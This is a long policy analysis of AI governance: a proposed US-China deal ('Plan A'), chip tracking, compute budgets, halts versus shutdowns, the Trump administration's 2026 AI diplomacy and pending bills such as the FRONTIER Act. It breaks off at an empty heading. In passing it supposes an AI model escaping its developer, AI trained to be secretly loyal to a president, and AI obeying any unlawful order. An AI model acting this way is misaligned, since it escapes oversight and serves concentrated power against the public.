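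The US and China could have room for a deal if both believed that the AI race might end in catastrophe. Suppose leadership in AI is worth 100 points, which a deal can divide between them. If the US thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning the race and China thinks its own chance is 50 percent, the US will want at least 80 points and China at least 50, and no deal can provide 130. Now suppose both come to believe that the race has a 30 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves neither with anything. Their minimum demands fall to 56 and 35 points, or 91 in total, so a deal becomes possible.

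However, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent, which would leave only 85 points to divide. Both governments would then need to believe that the race had about a 35 percent chance of ending in disaster. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same bargain can be impossible now and possible later. As long as China's leaders think their position will improve with time, they expect to do well without a deal.

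Better information about the danger may not be enough. Friedman points out that China's leaders could understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control. The Communist Party treats technological self-reliance as essential to its security, and it may not accept foreign inspectors in exchange for a few more chips. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands also control parts of the chip supply chain, and each would want something in return for cooperating.

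Friedman would start with narrower obligations, such as crisis hotlines, visits to declared civilian data centers, and shared tests for particular catastrophic abilities, with some relief from export controls in return for compliance. Kokotajlo doesn't expect everything to be settled in one agreement either. He compares a deal to American and Soviet cooperation in World War II, when officials who distrusted each other stayed in constant contact and worked out the details as they went. They disagree mainly about speed. Friedman's approach could take many years, and a hotline wouldn't limit AI development if companies automated their research in 2028.

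### Small steps

People who disagree about Plan A often support the same first steps. Friedman calls verification research and stronger regulatory capacity sensible investments. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists 23 measures, including better intelligence about foreign AI. *Radical Optionality* recommends building up the government's ability to regulate without creating significant barriers to innovation. The table combines these proposals with Kokotajlo's.

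| Step | Immediate effect | What it would prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Compute budget: 80 percent for customers, 20 percent for research and training | Slower AI progress | A binding limit that Congress could tighten and China could match |
| Chip tracking | Less smuggling | Proof of where each country's chips are |
| Monitoring devices for data centers | Little at first | A halt to training that doesn't cut off customers |
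| Whistleblower protection | Employees can report dangers more safely | A way to catch cheating that inspectors miss |
| Published rules for how models should behave | Outsiders can look for hidden agendas | Wider research transparency |
| Government expertise, including at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Better tests of new models | Officials who can judge when training is safe to resume |

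For a future deal, Kokotajlo thinks chip tracking matters more for helping the Chinese government find chips smuggled into China than for helping Americans find them, which is why Americans usually want it. If the Chinese government doesn't know where its own chips are, it can't prove that it has no secret project, even if it sincerely wants a deal. Kokotajlo would therefore either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them. In 2025, AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* listed chip tracking and an international chip registry among the things Plan A would need.

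Monitoring devices would make a deal easier to accept. The two countries could stop training today by sending people into the data centers to check that the chips were switched off, but then the chips couldn't serve customers either. Kokotajlo estimates that a crash program to build monitored data centers would take six to 18 months. If companies had already fitted existing data centers with suitable devices, customers would hardly notice the halt in training.

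Small steps also meet opposition. Critics call chip tracking Orwellian. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that it would apply to specialized chips that cost around $40,000 each and aren't found in phones or laptops. In 2025, a House committee considered softening a tracking bill by replacing continuous location checks with periodic ones. Trade groups still called the requirements "burdensome", according to Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*.

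The compute budget would delay AI much more than the other steps. Kokotajlo thinks AI companies now use perhaps half their compute for research and training, and that cutting this to 20 percent would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. An AI system that was 24 months away would then take 32 to 48 months to arrive. Anthropic's voluntary pause, by comparison, is likely to gain two or three days. The budget might also make AI slightly cheaper, because companies would have more compute left for customers.

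Kokotajlo admits that he hasn't worked out this idea in detail, and it has at least two problems. First, the rule would keep a company's research compute below what it would otherwise have been, but it would not hold AI progress to any fixed pace. If the company's total compute doubled every year, 20 percent of it would equal the amount used for research today in about 16 months. Second, enforcement may be harder than he expects. Training looks different from serving customers, but an AI agent doing research for its own developer runs in much the same way as one working for a customer, so inspectors would need to see the company's records as well as its machines.

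### Do small steps help or get in the way?

The argument for small steps is that a government learns to regulate through practice. A president who decided to limit AI training in 2029 would be much better off if the government already had trained inspectors, tested monitoring devices and a reliable list of data centers. Small steps also give more people a reason to defend the policy. For example, companies that make monitoring devices would lobby for rules that require their products.

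The argument against small first steps is that they use up attention. Congress might pass a modest AI law and move on, and campaigners would have used their best chance on a law that didn't stop the race. In Kokotajlo's own scenario, the companies keep racing after Congress passes the transparency act. Companies can also use small steps to delay. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* calls for institutions that can evaluate frontier AI and tell policymakers whether the risks warrant further safeguards or international coordination. It is reasonable to evaluate first, but the evaluation could go on until it was too late for the safeguards.

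The history of arms control and environmental treaties supports both arguments. The ozone treaty of 1985 set no limits, but it led to the Montreal Protocol. The partial nuclear test ban of 1963 ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, and with them most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public. But the two countries moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not agree on a text for a complete ban until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it three years later.

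The test ban removed what people were complaining about and left the arms race in place. A law that made AI companies pay for their own electricity could do the same, since many voters would lose interest while training continued. Whistleblower protection and data center inspections are less likely to have this effect because few voters are demanding them and few would notice if they passed. A small step is probably worth asking for if it gives officials a power or skill they would need for a halt, and less useful if it mainly gives politicians something to show voters.

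Advocates can ask for small steps and still openly support Plan A. It is probably better if they do, because a proposal nobody has discussed is unlikely to be ready when a policy window opens. But a movement has a limited number of lobbyists and meetings with senators, so it still has to choose what to ask for.

### Slowing down or shutting down

Supporters of Plan A and supporters of a shutdown mostly agree about the danger, but disagree mainly about whether a halt could last. Kokotajlo thinks it would eventually break down. He also worries that a secret project could overtake everyone else during a halt, whereas under Plan A the open projects could stay ahead of it. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that, by the AI Futures Project's calculations, a country that hid 1.5 percent of its compute would need somewhat more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion. He also notes that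 the treaties limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before the last one expired in 2026. Kokotajlo says he might switch to supporting a shutdown if he became convinced it was more feasible and more stable.

Those who prefer a shutdown reply that Plan A brings the world closer to dangerous AI before its deal breaks down, and that it requires officials to judge correctly, again and again, which systems are safe to build. Kokotajlo's own view supports the second point. He thinks that if Plan A fails, the most likely reason is that regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, probably in the early years.

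A shutdown is much easier to explain than Plan A, since it just means not building more powerful AI until people know how to do it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expects most people to reduce Plan A to a few sentences about slowing down, making a deal with China and monitoring compute. Even that short version includes a plan to destroy data centers if the deal fails and a promise that everything will still happen very fast. Kokotajlo complains that critics accuse him of wanting a global regulator, which the plan rules out. He concedes that Plan A is a pause in some ways and very much not one in others.

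The scenario's description of daily life may be an even bigger problem for a politician. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work, and the rest live well on a *citizens' dividend*, a regular payment from the government. A candidate who endorsed the whole plan would have to defend this to voters, 84 percent of whom call AI a threat to American workers, while one who endorsed a shutdown could promise to protect jobs.

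The shutdown is less simple in practice, because it would need much of what Plan A needs, including China's cooperation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an international agreement to halt the development of more dangerous AI while people kept using today's safe systems. The agreement relies on a coalition led by the United States and China, limits on large training runs and dangerous research, and extensive verification.

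The two governments might react differently to a halt. Washington wouldn't have to share its companies' research, which removes Friedman's main objection to Plan A from the American side. But a halt could keep China in second place, which Salib says Beijing will not accept. China's leaders might still agree if they feared American superintelligence more than they disliked being behind.

In Quinnipiac's September poll, more Americans supported slowing AI development than stopping it. Plan A can also appeal to people who want cures for diseases, officials who fear concentrated power, and many AI company employees. Some companies might tolerate it because they could keep developing and selling AI, while almost the whole industry would fight a shutdown. However, a shutdown appeals to people who care intensely, including workers who expect to lose their jobs and people who find building superhuman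 machines repugnant. They may be more willing to march, donate or vote on the issue, and politicians often respond more to such people than to a larger group with milder views.

A campaign for a shutdown could help Plan A by making it look moderate. The sociologist Herbert Haines found something similar in the American civil rights movement, where moderate organizations received more money as radical ones became more prominent. But opponents could use the demand for a shutdown to portray every limit on AI as an attempt to ban it. Campaigners for Plan A could in turn hurt the shutdown campaign by telling politicians that governments can safely allow AI as capable as the best human experts.

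The two groups can work together for quite a while. Both need governments to know where the chips are and to have the legal power to stop training, and Plan A itself begins with a halt of about six months. Their interests would diverge when Congress decided how the halt should end. Under Plan A, training would resume once the monitoring worked unless opponents found the votes to prevent it, whereas a shutdown would continue until people who wanted to resume found the votes to end it.

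## Persuading the current administration

President Trump's second term ends on January 20, 2029, so anyone who wants a governed plan before then must either win his cooperation or work around him. Plan A, as Scott Alexander describes it on Astral Codex Ten, assumes an easier partner, a "hypothetical wise statesman president" who sees the danger and makes China an offer. Trump has called the danger a hoax, but he has also forced a company to switch off two frontier models and agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, on an emergency channel for AI incidents. Some campaigners think he could go much further.

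### The record since July 2025

The administration set its AI policy in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, which declares that the country is in a race for "global dominance". The plan also changed the US strategy for winning that race. CNAS (2025), a Washington defense think tank, observed at the time that President Biden had relied mainly on keeping advanced chips away from other countries, whereas Trump wanted the rest of the world to build on American technology.

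The administration's first binding steps removed limits on AI. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a process for finding state AI laws to challenge and linked it to federal grants. A month later, the Justice Department created a task force solely to challenge such laws. In March 2026, the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some of them, according to the Wilson Center. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models were a brief exception to this pattern.

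When the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September, Trump refused almost at once. He told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails", but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", Stanciuc reports. On September 14 he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). He also phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and dismissed the idea of robots taking over the world (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

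Ten days later, Trump received Xi at the White House. Xi urged that AI remain "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for serious incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline, but it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

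The White House said the US and China would both call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's version of the same sentences says "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, Mills (2026) reports that Trade Representative Jamieson Greer confirmed "no specific new AI developments" and that Trump said he intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is".

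The following week, the leaders of six large technology companies signed the voluntary accord on safety assessments and internal controls, but Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). On October 4 he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees AI mainly as a security problem. The task force can prepare a decision, but its creation does not itself restrict anyone.

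By late October, American and Chinese officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of Trump and Xi's next meeting, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). On November 19, in Shenzhen, he and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

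Under the main guardrail, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it afterward, neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he called this one of the trip's major achievements. The agreement extends Biden and Xi's November 2024 promise that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But it concerns military uses of AI. It would not stop either country from building more powerful systems, and nothing Bessent described would let one country check on the other.

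Trump's language went from "hoax" to "guardrails" in ten weeks, but his policy changed much less. Apart from the June controls, the main binding measures in this record either removed domestic rules or restricted sales to China. The dialogue, the incident channel and the accord with the companies are voluntary, but they still have some value to supporters of a governed plan, because American and Chinese officials now have a reason to meet regularly about AI. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 in December, according to NCUSCR's *Summarizing Shenzhen* (2026).

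### Who advises the president, and what moves them

Trump makes major decisions himself, often quickly and in public. The people below can put a proposal in front of him or talk him out of one.

| Person | Position | What he has said or done about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary, prominent in the AI talks with China | Worked to create the incident channel; says American labs must keep their lead |
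| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary, in charge of export licenses | Restricted Anthropic's models in June and reserved the right to do it again |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Leads the Super Intelligence Force |
| Michael Kratsios | Director of the White House science office | Coordinates the Action Plan; his priorities are removing barriers to innovation, energy and exports |
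| JD Vance | Vice president | Read *AI 2027*; has doubted that the US could pause if China did not |
| David Sacks | Former White House AI czar | Called the companies' appeal "regulatory capture" and said they could slow down without anyone's permission |
| Jensen Huang | Head of Nvidia, outside the government | Dismisses AI risks as overblown |
| Steve Bannon | Former Trump strategist, outside the government | Signed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence |

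Bessent looks like the most useful person to approach about China. On November 11, before the APEC meeting in Shenzhen, he said he hoped the two countries would build a channel for warning each other of risks and compare their standards for testing models, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix (凤凰网). An exchange on testing is a small request, and it would give both countries practice in showing each other evidence. However, a governed plan would also have to limit the competition between them, and Bessent treats competition as separate from safety. He told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

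Vance may be easier to interest in the larger idea. When the New York Times asked him in a May 2025 interview whether the government could pause AI if it became too dangerous, he said he didn't know, because China might carry on. That is an objection to a unilateral slowdown, which a verified deal is meant to address. Sacks's objection is harder to meet. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) quotes him defining victory as "the whole world consolidates around the American tech stack", but Plan A would deliberately help other countries catch up.

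National security arguments have moved this administration more than any others, as the June controls showed. Officials had been hearing warnings since at least March, when Anthropic's leaders told the White House that the new system was an "unstoppable weapon", according to participants whose account the Wilson Center relays. But the security argument also supports racing. Bessent cites cyberattacks that use Chinese models as a reason for American companies to stay ahead. Campaigners would do better to describe a danger that staying ahead does not reduce, such as an American model that escapes from its developer.

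Arguments about children have also produced small results. In May 2025, Trump signed a law that Melania Trump had championed against publishing sexual images without consent, including AI fakes. His March 2026 proposal to Congress would have left states free to protect children while overriding other state AI laws. Concern about jobs has led to retraining, including about $50 million in federal grants. Officials who support retraining assume the technology is coming, so this concern has not so far made them want to slow it down.

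Religious figures have had the least visible effect on the administration, and none of its main AI decisions seems to have come from their influence. Vance, a Catholic convert, said in the same 2025 interview that the American government was poorly placed to offer moral leadership on AI and that the Church could do it better. Pope Leo XIV has made AI a theme of his papacy. Religious conservatives could still matter if they persuaded Republican politicians that superintelligence was morally wrong as well as risky.

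### The case for trying now

Some campaigners are mainly trying to persuade Trump. Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, wants to win over about a dozen people who could persuade Trump to propose an AI treaty with Xi. The coalition's list includes Vance, Bannon, Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and OpenAI's Sam Altman, and it has written a memo of more than 350 pages on what each of them believes. Guerreschi thinks conditions for a treaty may be better in 2025–2027 than at any foreseeable later time.

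The timing argument is strong for anyone who expects AI to advance quickly. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he saw a 50% chance of AI research being fully automated by the end of 2028, three weeks before Trump leaves office. Even if full automation takes a few years longer, preparations for a deal in 2029 would have to begin under Trump. The argument is weaker only for people who expect the critical period to come in the mid-2030s or later.

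Trump's readiness to act without Congress is a more mixed advantage. He imposed the June controls by letter, and he collected tariffs for about a year before the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the authority. A halt to training that survived a year in court would cover the first six-month pause in Plan A. But courts can also rule quickly, as when the Supreme Court decided the case about President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in less than two months. Trump or his successor could also easily undo orders issued without Congress.

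Another approach is to appeal to Trump's liking for deals. Jason Hausenloy, an AI safety researcher, does this in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025). He proposes that the United States compete hard in ordinary AI products while making sure that nobody builds superintelligence. Trump could threaten cyberattacks on data centers that broke the deal, though Hausenloy thinks this might be unnecessary because many senior Chinese academics are also worried. Sam Altman has tried flattery, telling Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for an agreement on AI safety.

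The summits of 2026 were a fair test of this theory. Trump met Xi in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) describes him as "remarkably warm" to Xi in September. But according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), that summit extended the countries' trade truce by only two months and left the main disputes over tariffs, rare earths and technology for the next round. China was behind on its earlier promise to buy American farm products. Under the January 2020 trade deal, from Trump's first term, it had also bought less than 60 percent of the goods and services it promised to buy. Trump clearly likes to announce deals, but Plan A also needs a president who will spend years making sure that both sides carry one out.

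A deal also needs Xi, and Guerreschi is too confident about him. He argues that because Xi has repeatedly called for global AI governance, the critical question is whether Trump will join him. But Xi's calls for governance don't mean he would accept inspectors, and he may have other aims. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consulting firm, told Forlini that Xi sees AI as a rare chance to change the technological balance of power. Paul Triolo of DGA, an advisory firm, thinks Xi wants serious talks on the safety of frontier models, but that the two countries don't agree on which models to test, how to test them or what role governments should play. Persuading Trump would not change Xi's aims or settle those disagreements.

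### Would Republicans follow him?

The last argument for trying now is that Trump could win over people who would reject the same plan from a Democrat. This is the idea behind the saying "only Nixon could go to China". Richard Nixon had built his career on fighting communism, so few Americans could suspect him of communist sympathies when he visited Beijing in February 1972. Researchers have studied the idea with mathematical models and experiments.

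The economists Alex Cukierman and Mariano Tommasi explained the logic in *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (1998). In their model, leaders know more than voters about what the situation requires, and voters aren't sure what leaders want. A dove would probably want peace with an enemy in any case, so voters learn little when one proposes it. They have more reason to conclude that the facts demand peace when a hawk proposes it. Under some conditions, a leader's chances of re-election rise as the proposal moves further from the party's usual position. The effect depends on voters believing that circumstances, not the leader's preferences, have changed.

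Kenneth Schultz, a political scientist, added the foreign rival in *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005). In his model, a leader who will later face an election must decide whether to risk a cooperative move that the rival could exploit. Doves are more willing to take the risk, but voters worry that they will be too soft if the rival cheats. Extreme hawks have little interest in cooperating. Lasting cooperation is most likely when a moderate hawk makes the first move.

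Both papers show how a hawk's advantage could arise, but neither measures whether real voters behave that way. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested this in a series of survey experiments with Americans, reported in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). Participants read about a hypothetical president dealing with a foreign rival. The researchers randomly varied whether the president was a hawk or a dove and whether he tried to make peace. Hawks who tried to make peace fared better with the public than doves who did. People had more confidence in the policy when it came from a hawk, and they were more likely to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. The advantage held whether the peace effort succeeded or failed.

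This is fairly good evidence that a president with a tough reputation loses less support for making peace. It applies to Trump less neatly than campaigners hope. He is hawkish on trade with China but openly friendly with Xi, so a deal with Xi would surprise few people. He is much more hawkish about AI itself. If he announced that the danger he had called a hoax was real, many Republicans would probably take notice, as Cukierman and Tommasi's model predicts.

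Trump's habit of reversing himself weakens the effect. Voters who have seen him change course many times could easily attribute another change to a phone call, a business interest or a wish for a prize. The experiments also used fictional presidents whom participants knew only from a short description, whereas nearly every American already has a firm opinion of Trump, and most disapprove of his handling of AI. Democrats who would support a slowdown from another president might oppose his, so he could lose votes among Democrats while gaining them among Republicans.

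The hawk's advantage also applies to the public, though Republican voters need less persuading than their leaders, since most already want stricter regulation. Trump could still give political cover to Republican senators, whose votes a treaty would need. He provided such cover when he met North Korea's Kim Jong Un in 2018 and 2019. Most Republican voters approved, and few Republicans in Congress tried to stop him, but the talks collapsed without an agreement on nuclear weapons. Nixon didn't finish normalizing relations with China either. The two countries established full diplomatic relations only in 1979, under Jimmy Carter, a Democrat.

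### Reasons to doubt he can be persuaded

Trump has tied his success to the AI boom. He hardly campaigned on AI in 2024, but by the end of 2025 he had made it central to his presidency. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* quoted a Republican consultant who works with AI companies as calling AI "arguably a legacy on par with our greatest presidents". Trump also connected AI with China, which a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement had doubted politicians would ever do, but he concluded that the United States must win. To adopt a governed plan, he would have to give up that conclusion and probably accept a fall in the stock market.

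Critics often blame his closeness to the industry. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, said the Action Plan "reads like the wish list for Silicon Valley's big A.I. firms", as quoted in the institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful LLM*. That explanation fits his 2025 policy well but fits his position in September 2026 poorly, because some of the largest AI developers asked him to help slow AI development and he refused. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

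The people Trump listened to make their money differently from Anthropic and OpenAI. Nvidia sells chips to competing AI developers, so a cap on training would hurt it even if the cap made AI companies safer. Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned in November after reports about his personal conduct and returned less than two weeks later, and Trump claimed credit for bringing him back, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). A campaign that relies on Anthropic and OpenAI to persuade Trump is therefore using messengers he distrusts. He might be more receptive to generals, Republican governors or the heads of banks that had suffered AI-assisted attacks.

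The president's past reversals suggest that he might change his mind, but also that he might later change it back. In the fall of 2026, he called the danger a hoax, agreed to a dialogue about it, rejected cooperation with China and then agreed on guardrails with China. A Chinese negotiator would have to consider how long any American promise would last. Beijing might still accept an arrangement in which the two sides exchanged concessions every few months, since neither would lose much if it ended. It would be far more reluctant to let American inspectors into its data centers, because it could not take back what they had learned.

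Friedman objects to Plan A on similar grounds, arguing that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on. Kokotajlo, quoted by Zvi, answers that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen. That is a reasonable defense of publishing the plan, but it gives a donor little reason to pay to persuade Trump to adopt all of it when Bessent's exchange on testing is achievable.

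### What if persuasion works?

A governed plan would give the executive branch a list of every large data center, the power to stop training, and a large say in which AI systems are safe enough to continue. Some people who accept that AI is dangerous would still not want this president, or perhaps any president, to have these powers.

The simplest abuse would be to favor friends and punish critics. Safety decisions require judgment, so an official could ask one company for more tests while approving its rival, and a bad motive would be hard to prove. The administration's unlawful designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk has already given people grounds for suspicion. A president with control over training could do far more damage to a company than that, and could quietly demand favors from every company, such as chatbots that described him kindly before an election.

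Exempting the government's own AI would be worse. If the limits applied to private developers while secret military and intelligence projects continued, the state could have much more capable AI than anyone else. Presidents who wanted to break the law have always needed soldiers, agents and civil servants to help them, and some of those people refused. AI systems could take over much of that work and might obey every order. *Liberty by Design* says Americans should assume that they will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and warns against automating the military and the executive branch without also strengthening the checks on them.

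Critics of Plan A make a broader version of this charge, saying that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research was permissible and cap the world's computing power. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that American and Chinese regulators would coordinate only to ban extremely dangerous research, and would have to do so openly because companies would publish the evidence behind the bans.

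Research transparency would help most against hidden control. To make an AI secretly loyal to the president, a company or agency would have to train it that way, and outsiders could look for signs of this in the published methods. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the evaluation group METR, makes this point about the AI systems that governments and armies may come to depend on. Kokotajlo compares this transparency to the ingredient label on food. Competition among developers would also let customers leave a biased product, and it would keep any single firm from manipulating an election. Inspections would help too, since a president who wanted to train a secret model in a declared data center would have to hide it from Chinese inspectors as well as American ones.

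These protections cover how developers train AI much better than how governments use it. Plan A, for good reason, keeps the data centers that serve customers private, including when the customer is the government. An agency could take a model whose training everyone had inspected and use it to read the messages of every journalist in the country. Competition helps only a little, because if one company refused such work, the agency could go to another, and every American developer would depend on the same government for permission to train its next model.

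The order of events is also a problem, because a president would get the power to halt training in the first months, while companies elsewhere would need years to catch up. Research transparency might not arrive at all. The METR employee calls it "a very tall order", because the government would have to force powerful companies to give away extremely valuable secrets, and expects something more limited that relies on outside auditors. A cruder deal without research transparency, like the one in the AI Futures Project's exercise, would be the easiest version for a president to adopt by order, but it offers the least protection against him. In a discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, its authors also concede that beyond transparency and the threat to destroy compute, countries would have to muddle through case by case, which would leave much of the discretion to presidents.

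But rejecting the plan would not remove the danger of executive power. Kokotajlo thinks a race could leave one to three companies in control of most of the economy, and a president could take those companies over. Fear of executive power is therefore a weak reason to prefer the race to the full Plan A, though it is a good reason to refuse a version that has only the power to halt. Safer terms would bind secret government projects as well as private ones, give Congress the inspection records, and let a court rule quickly when a company said it had been singled out. Trump could promise all of this in an executive order but revoke it with another, so the safeguards would have to come from Congress.

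## Working through the new Congress and the next president

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress on January 3, 2027, but President Trump can veto whatever they pass until his term ends in January 2029. Until then, the new majority can investigate AI companies largely as it likes, but it can bind them only with Trump's agreement or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

### What Democrats can do without the president

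Committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, which legally require people to testify or hand over documents. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked five AI developers to describe their security practices and report cases in which their systems did things nobody intended, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The companies were free to ignore that request, but ignoring a subpoena is much riskier. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, already wants AI executives to testify under oath.

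Hearings would help a governed plan most by revealing facts that only the companies know, such as how much compute each one uses for research and how much of that research AI already does. The government would need these figures to set a sensible limit on training. Committees could also demand the administration's unpublished framework for early access to models. But committees have less power over officials than over companies, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute an official who defies a subpoena, and a civil lawsuit to enforce one can take years.

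AI safety will have to compete for the committees' time. National Journal's *Democrats lay groundwork for a firehose of legislative and investigative efforts* (2026) predicts investigations, regulatory rollbacks and attempts to impeach cabinet members. Much of the attention to AI is currently on Nvidia. Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026) reports that Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker of the House, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department after the company reinstated Jensen Huang. Several Republicans who work on China and intelligence also want answers.

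The Nvidia investigation could still help a governed plan, because it concerns whether advanced chips are reaching China illegally. On December 3, Huang told senators he now believes that smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). If Congress concludes that smuggling is common, it will have a good reason to require chip tracking, which a deal with China would also need.

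Congress's power over spending depends partly on the president. Either house can refuse to pay for something, such as the Justice Department task force that challenges state AI laws. But to fund inspectors or attach conditions to an agency's budget, Congress has to pass a bill that the president signs. Democrats can put the conditions into a bill that Trump needs and dare him to veto it, but this doesn't always work. Senate Democrats held out for health insurance subsidies during the 43-day government shutdown of late 2025 and didn't get them. Even a signed bill might not produce inspectors, because the administration has withheld money that Congress had already approved.

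### What needs a signature or a two-thirds vote

Any new legal duty for AI companies needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote of both houses. Democrats will have about 54 of the 100 Senate seats, so they would need around six Republican senators to end debate on most bills. To override a veto, they would need around 13 Republican senators and a few dozen House Republicans.

Congress overrode only one of Trump's ten first-term vetoes, his veto of the annual defense bill. He had rejected it partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits, but members of both parties wanted the bill badly enough to defy him on technology policy. That makes the defense bill the most promising place for small AI measures, such as chip tracking or money for verification research. Ed Mills, who follows policy for the investment bank Raymond James, told Claims Journal that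 Democrats could try attaching AI measures to any bill that must pass each year. He thinks "the probability of legislation is much higher than people anticipate", especially after a crisis.

The Democrats' agenda is more modest than a governed plan. Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, has named the effect of data centers on electricity bills as a priority. Other Democrats want independent testing of advanced models and clearer rules on when companies are liable for harm. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent AI agency. None of these proposals would limit training, although Congress could later give a new agency that power.

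### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act, which is now the main frontier AI bill before the House. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Any bill that hasn't passed by January 3 expires with the old Congress, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

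The bill's requirements rise with the size of the developer. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need an outside body to certify that they follow their chosen safety framework, according to FAI, a conservative technology think tank. The very largest, which PolicyRisk describes as firms with more than $5 billion in revenue, would have to hire a government-licensed evaluator to judge whether their precautions are good enough, a much harder test than following their own rules.

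The evaluator could see unredacted records at any time. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, according to Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The secretary could then suspend the model's development as well as its release. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

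This emergency power is the most important part of the bill for a governed plan, because no current statute clearly allows the government to stop a training run inside the United States. But the secretary would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, so could not slow the whole industry because of a danger two years away. Fathom, a nonprofit that supports the bill, also wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. The maximum civil penalty for defying an emergency order is $10 million, which Anthropic took in about every three hours in the first half of 2026. The possibility of criminal charges would probably frighten executives more.

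Senators have been negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their September draft included a federal power to block unsafe models and a *duty of care*, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Gold (2026) reports in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed about how far to go.

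### Anthropic's draft

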